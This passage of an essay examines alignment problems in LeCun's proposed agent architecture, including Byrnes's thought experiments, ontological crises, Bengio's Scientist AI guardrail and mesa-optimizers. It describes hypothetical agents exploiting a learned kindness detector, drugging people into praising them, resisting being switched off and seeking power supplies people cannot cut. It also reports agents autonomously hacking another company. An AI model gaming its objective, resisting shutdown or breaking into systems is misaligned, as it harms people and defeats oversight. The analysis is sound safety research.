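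In the 2022 design, the configurator could also get around the check by turning down a guardrail's weight, as in the pan example. LeCun calls this module "the most mysterious" part of the proposal. He suggests letting it adjust only the weights of the intrinsic cost, since more complicated control could make the guardrails unreliable. A written minimum for each guardrail's weight would be a simple further precaution. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that people could change the agent's motivations only through the configurator, and that LeCun's paper doesn't specify the guardrail terms.

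Habits could also let the agent bypass its hard-wired cost. Planning is slow, so the agent would train a fast policy to imitate its own best plans. When it acts on this policy, it uses neither the world model nor the cost to choose the action. Even a policy trained on safe plans could learn a shortcut, as the Pong agents did, and no guardrail would stop it from following that shortcut in a new situation. Engineers could score the policy's proposals before the agent acts, but this would lose some of the speed.

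LeCun's paper also allows signals from the cost to flow back into the perception module and the world model, for learning as well as planning. A perception module trained to lower the cost could do so by omitting pain from its output. The paper's main method, training the module only to predict what happens next, avoids that incentive.

### A kindness detector inside the written cost

The most detailed criticism is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, by the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2023). Part of it applies even if the agent perceives everything correctly. If the agent is built to avoid low battery charge and people might refuse to recharge it, a good planner will look for a power supply they can't cut off. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives to gain control. This tendency of many goals to favour the same means,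 such as resources and self-preservation, is called *instrumental convergence*.

Deleting those terms wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent whose goal is to design a better solar cell also benefits from more resources and fewer interruptions. Curiosity may also be necessary. LeCun told Manyika that AI systems should try actions whose results they can't predict reliably, so that they can correct their models.

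Something in the cost therefore has to count in people's favour. LeCun's paper suggests rewarding the agent for perceiving joy in people nearby and making their pain unpleasant to it. Nobody knows how to write a formula that recognises joy in a video, so Byrnes guesses at how engineers would do it:

1. They record video from the robot's cameras.
2. People rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether anyone nearby is experiencing joy or is in pain.
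3. The engineers combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it.
4. They train a network to predict this score from new video.
5. They freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost.

The hard-wired goal now contains a learned detector. Freezing prevents later training from changing it, but its grounding still came from training.

Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until they deliriously praise it. The detector might correctly report joy, company and praise. The problem in this case is the five questions, which leave out most of what matters about how people live.

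In his next example, the detector is wrong. The AI finds that films of happy people also lower its cost, starts making its own, and discovers that certain textures produce extraordinarily good scores. The AI is exploiting the detector's error, and better questions wouldn't prevent this. If people then threatened to switch off the films, the planner would have a reason to stop them.

The critic can fail in a different way, because it learns from past intrinsic costs but must judge plans unlike any the agent has tried. The CoinRun network's reward estimate did the same job, and it came to give high value to the end wall instead of the coin. So a critic trained on a perfect intrinsic cost could still favour the wrong outcome, which would be goal misgeneralization in a design with a hand-written goal.

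Byrnes's scenarios are thought experiments, and he admits that LeCun may have had a different procedure in mind. But robots trained on visual judges and planners that search learned world models have already exploited errors of this kind on a small scale. Those experiments don't show how extreme the errors would become in a far more capable system.

Byrnes also concedes that a modular design gives engineers more ways to intervene than a single network would. They know which part is the world model, which is the critic, and how each is updated, even if the contents of each part are hard to read.

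### Freezing the detector or retraining it

A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal variables rather than raw video. This could make the detector harder to fool, since a good world model should represent a happy person and a film of one differently. Byrnes agrees that it might help, but it also makes labelling harder. If the variables describe someone who is physically comfortable but distressed, people have to work out which aspect the agent is representing before they can score it.

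The variables also change as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes one training method, VICReg, which makes each component of the internal state vary, keeps the components as independent as possible, and makes future states easy to predict from earlier ones. Swapping two components doesn't change how well the state meets these requirements, so VICReg doesn't determine which component represents what.

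Suppose the first component of the world model's state tracks a person's pain, the second tracks the brightness of the room, and the hand-written cost is 10 times the first component. A person in severe pain in a dim room gives the state (0.9, 0.1) and a cost of 9. Engineers then train a new world model that stores the same information in the opposite order. The same person in the same room now gives the state (0.1, 0.9) and a cost of 1. A healthy person in a bright room gives a cost of 9, so the agent turns off the lights to reduce it.

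A complete exchange is plausible only if engineers train a new model from scratch. In a model that learns continuously, a component's meaning would more likely drift, which could be harder to notice.

Engineers could repair the mismatch by retraining the detector along with the world model, but training would then determine again what counts as pain, and a goal that must be repeatedly retrained is no longer immutable. The agent's own actions could also affect the new training examples. If it has spent a year flattering the people who label them, their ratings may train the detector to favor flattery.

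One commenter on Byrnes's essay answers that immutability is a matter of degree. People could update the world model and the intrinsic cost slowly, between versions, and check that the concepts still match. The commenter suggests that high-level concepts might have to stay nearly constant for five years so that people could adjust. This resembles the screw-fastening robot, whose torque limit changes only after a specialist approves the change. But it restricts the learning that the world model is meant to do.

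The same commenter proposed an "altruism controller", which would track how much of each plan's score comes from kindness terms and how much from terms such as energy and resources. If the resource terms dominated a long-term plan to an unusual degree, the agent would have to reconsider it. This could catch a plan to seize a power supply, but it would miss the films of happy people, because they score well on the kindness terms. The commenter also concedes that the controller could fail or be tampered with.

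### LeCun's comparison with jets

LeCun has publicly answered such worries by saying that safety is an engineering problem. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) reports that he told a discussion in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear and take control. In *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 金融界 (2026) reports his view that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risks of autonomous agents.

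Gradual progress helps because engineers can study an error in a weak system before they build a stronger one. For example, they found robot arms learning to open the wrong drawer in experiments where the mistake did no harm. Standards also work when they limit what a system can reach, whatever its goals.

The comparison with jets fails when a planner searches for errors. Engineers can test a wing under the loads it will meet in flight, but a planner can select situations that the tests left out. A stronger planner searches more widely, so a detector that was adequate for one generation of planners may fail with the next.

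In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

Better sandboxes might well have prevented the incident. But if LeCun is right that the agents were following instructions, the case shows how much a written objective can leave out. His own design would have needed a cost term for breaking into other people's computers, and a way to recognise a break-in. (The agents didn't use his architecture, so the incident isn't a test of it.)

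### When a better model replaces the old concepts

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an older and more general version of the problem with changing variables. It considers an agent whose goal refers to the states in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, the goal may no longer be defined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology being the set of things that a model treats as real. He looks for a mapping between the two models that preserves the effects of actions, and uses it to transfer the goal.

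In a simplified example of such a mapping, a care robot's old model has two states for a patient, "well", with a utility of 1, and "unwell", with a utility of 0. In this model, a certain drug makes an unwell patient well, a well patient stays well, and waiting changes nothing.

The robot then learns a better model with three states: ill, sedated and recovered. Giving an ill patient the drug only sedates them. If the robot waits, a sedated patient has a 10% chance of becoming ill again within the hour. Another dose keeps the patient sedated. Recovered patients stay recovered whatever the robot does.

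To transfer the goal, the robot maps each new state to "well" or "unwell", using both labels at least once. For each of the six combinations of a state and an action, it calculates the probability that the resulting state has a different label from the one the old model predicted. The best mapping has the lowest sum of these probabilities.

| Ill | Sedated | Recovered | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
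| Unwell | Well | Well | 0.1 |
| Unwell | Unwell | Well | 2 |

The other four possible mappings have totals between 1 and 3.1. The mismatches in the second row come from the drug, which the old model predicts will make patients well. The first row matches the old model except for the 10% chance of relapse, so the robot chooses that mapping. Sedation now has the same utility as recovery, so the robot has no reason to look for a cure.

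This is a faithful translation of the old goal, because "well" in the old model was the state that the drug produced. The people who wrote the goal meant recovery, but the old model could not represent the difference between recovery and that state. De Blanc's own method uses probabilistic mappings in both directions. He treats it as a possible approach, not a solution, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

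Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, posed a version of the problem with a much less vague goal. In his *diamond-maximiser* problem, a programmer with unlimited computing power has to write a program that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond is clearly defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But if the program learns its own physics, its model may contain protons and electrons and no variable for "carbon". The goal then has to pick out every nucleus with six protons, and must still pick out the same nuclei if the program discovers a deeper theory. Kindness is even harder to specify because it has no clear definition.

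The pointers problem is a version of this difficulty that concerns human values, since an AI's model may not contain a variable for each thing people care about. The weeding robot mostly avoids the difficulty because people chose its two concepts in advance, but in LeCun's design, training also produces the concepts.

### Whether good learners find human concepts

More hopefully, good learners may tend to find the same concepts because those concepts are useful for prediction. John Wentworth calls this the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. If it holds, an AI that learns to predict the world will have something like "tree" or "person" among its internal variables, and people will only have to locate it.

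LeCun's account of science fits this idea. He told Manyika that a good representation keeps what helps prediction and discards the rest. For example, the ideal gas law predicts a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume without using the positions of its molecules. Anyone trying to predict how gases behave would have good reason to invent the concept of temperature.

Training a network to predict video also pushes it harder to distinguish pedestrians from red lights than training it to decide when to stop a car. In a video, pedestrians walk away and traffic lights turn green, so a world model that confuses the two will make bad predictions.

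There is some direct evidence from trained networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pictures that a vision model represents as similar have captions that a language model also represents as similar. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. However, the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the paper leaves open whether that is a lot.

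This evidence is about whether networks agree with each other, and they could do so without agreeing with people. Some of the agreement may also come from the data, since the networks learned from pictures and text that people made. The hypothesis seems most plausible for physical objects. It is less reassuring for kindness, because a good predictor of human behaviour needs separate concepts for being happy and looking happy, and labels from people who watch videos may pick out looking happy.

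Finding the right concept would still not make it safe to optimise, because a planner needs only one usable error.

### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to remove the planner instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but has no goals. One part generates theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his co-authors, like LeCun, describe their system as safe by design, but theirs is not supposed to act at all, while LeCun's agent acts on fixed goals.

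People could use Scientist AI for research or as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block it if that probability is too high.

Considering several theories at once makes the guardrail more cautious. Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being right and gives a proposed action a 0.1% chance of causing harm. A rival theory has a 10% chance of being right and puts the risk at 30%. The overall probability of harm is

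0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.031

With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would allow it.

The theories could include different interpretations of "harm", which would address part of the grounding problem. If sedating someone counts as harm under one plausible interpretation, the guardrail can take that into account without first deciding which interpretation is correct. LeCun's fixed cost has no such mechanism unless its designers add one.

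But the protection fails if none of the theories predicts a certain kind of harm. An agent that searches for plans the guardrail will approve could find one that causes that harm, even if the guardrail has no goals. Scientist AI therefore removes the planner from the predictor, but people may well connect the predictor to a planner elsewhere.

### Can a predictor have goals of its own?

Both proposals assume that learning to predict produces only a predictor. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain why training might produce more. Training selects a network for its performance, not for how it works inside. On some tasks, a network may perform well by running its own search for outputs that score highly on an internal objective. They call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective can match the training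 objective on the training data and differ elsewhere.

Training a model to predict people could favour this kind of search, because people plan. To forecast a chess player's next move, it helps to work out which moves are good. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported something close to this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied a network that had learned to predict the moves favoured by a separate search program. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a small added network could identify the best move two turns ahead from the chess network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

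This shows that a network trained on prediction can learn to look ahead, but not that it has winning at chess as a goal in any sense that would carry over to other situations. A model can simulate a planner to predict what the planner will do, just as a novelist can work out a murderer's next step without planning a murder. The danger would arise if a search selected the model's *predictions* for their effect on the world.

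In LeCun's design, such predictions could control the agent. Lowering one forecast of harm from 0.20 to 0.01 was enough to send the robot with the hot pan straight at the child. A world model with an objective of its own could steer the robot without access to its motors, by predicting better outcomes for plans that served that objective.

Byrnes thinks a hidden planner in the world model is unlikely in this kind of architecture and that engineers could guard against it. He sees the obvious danger as the intended planner working as designed to minimise a bad cost. A commenter replied that, even without a hidden planner, the critic may not learn to predict the intrinsic cost correctly, or the actor may learn to maximise something other than what the critic measures.

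Ordinary accuracy training also works against a hidden objective. If the world model underestimates the harm from a plan and the agent carries it out, the result contradicts the forecast and training can correct the model, though this may happen too late to prevent the harm. The agent never tests the plans it rejects, so a model could make good plans look bad for years without a visible error. Engineers could check for this by running a sample of rejected plans in a simulator.

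A predictor can even influence the world without any hidden search, if training scores forecasts that people act on. Suppose a model publishes a bank's chance of failure, and customers react so strongly that the true chance always becomes the published one. Forecasts of 1%, 50% and 99% would then all be perfectly calibrated, but the usual penalty for forecasting errors would average 0.69 for the 50% forecast and 0.056 for the other two. Training therefore favours the extreme forecasts because they make the outcome more predictable, regardless of whether the bank survives.

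Training only on old recordings removes this incentive, because a forecast cannot change what has already happened. Scientist AI could learn largely in this way. LeCun's agent would also learn from recordings, but it would keep adjusting its world model to the results of its own actions, and those results depend partly on what the model predicted.
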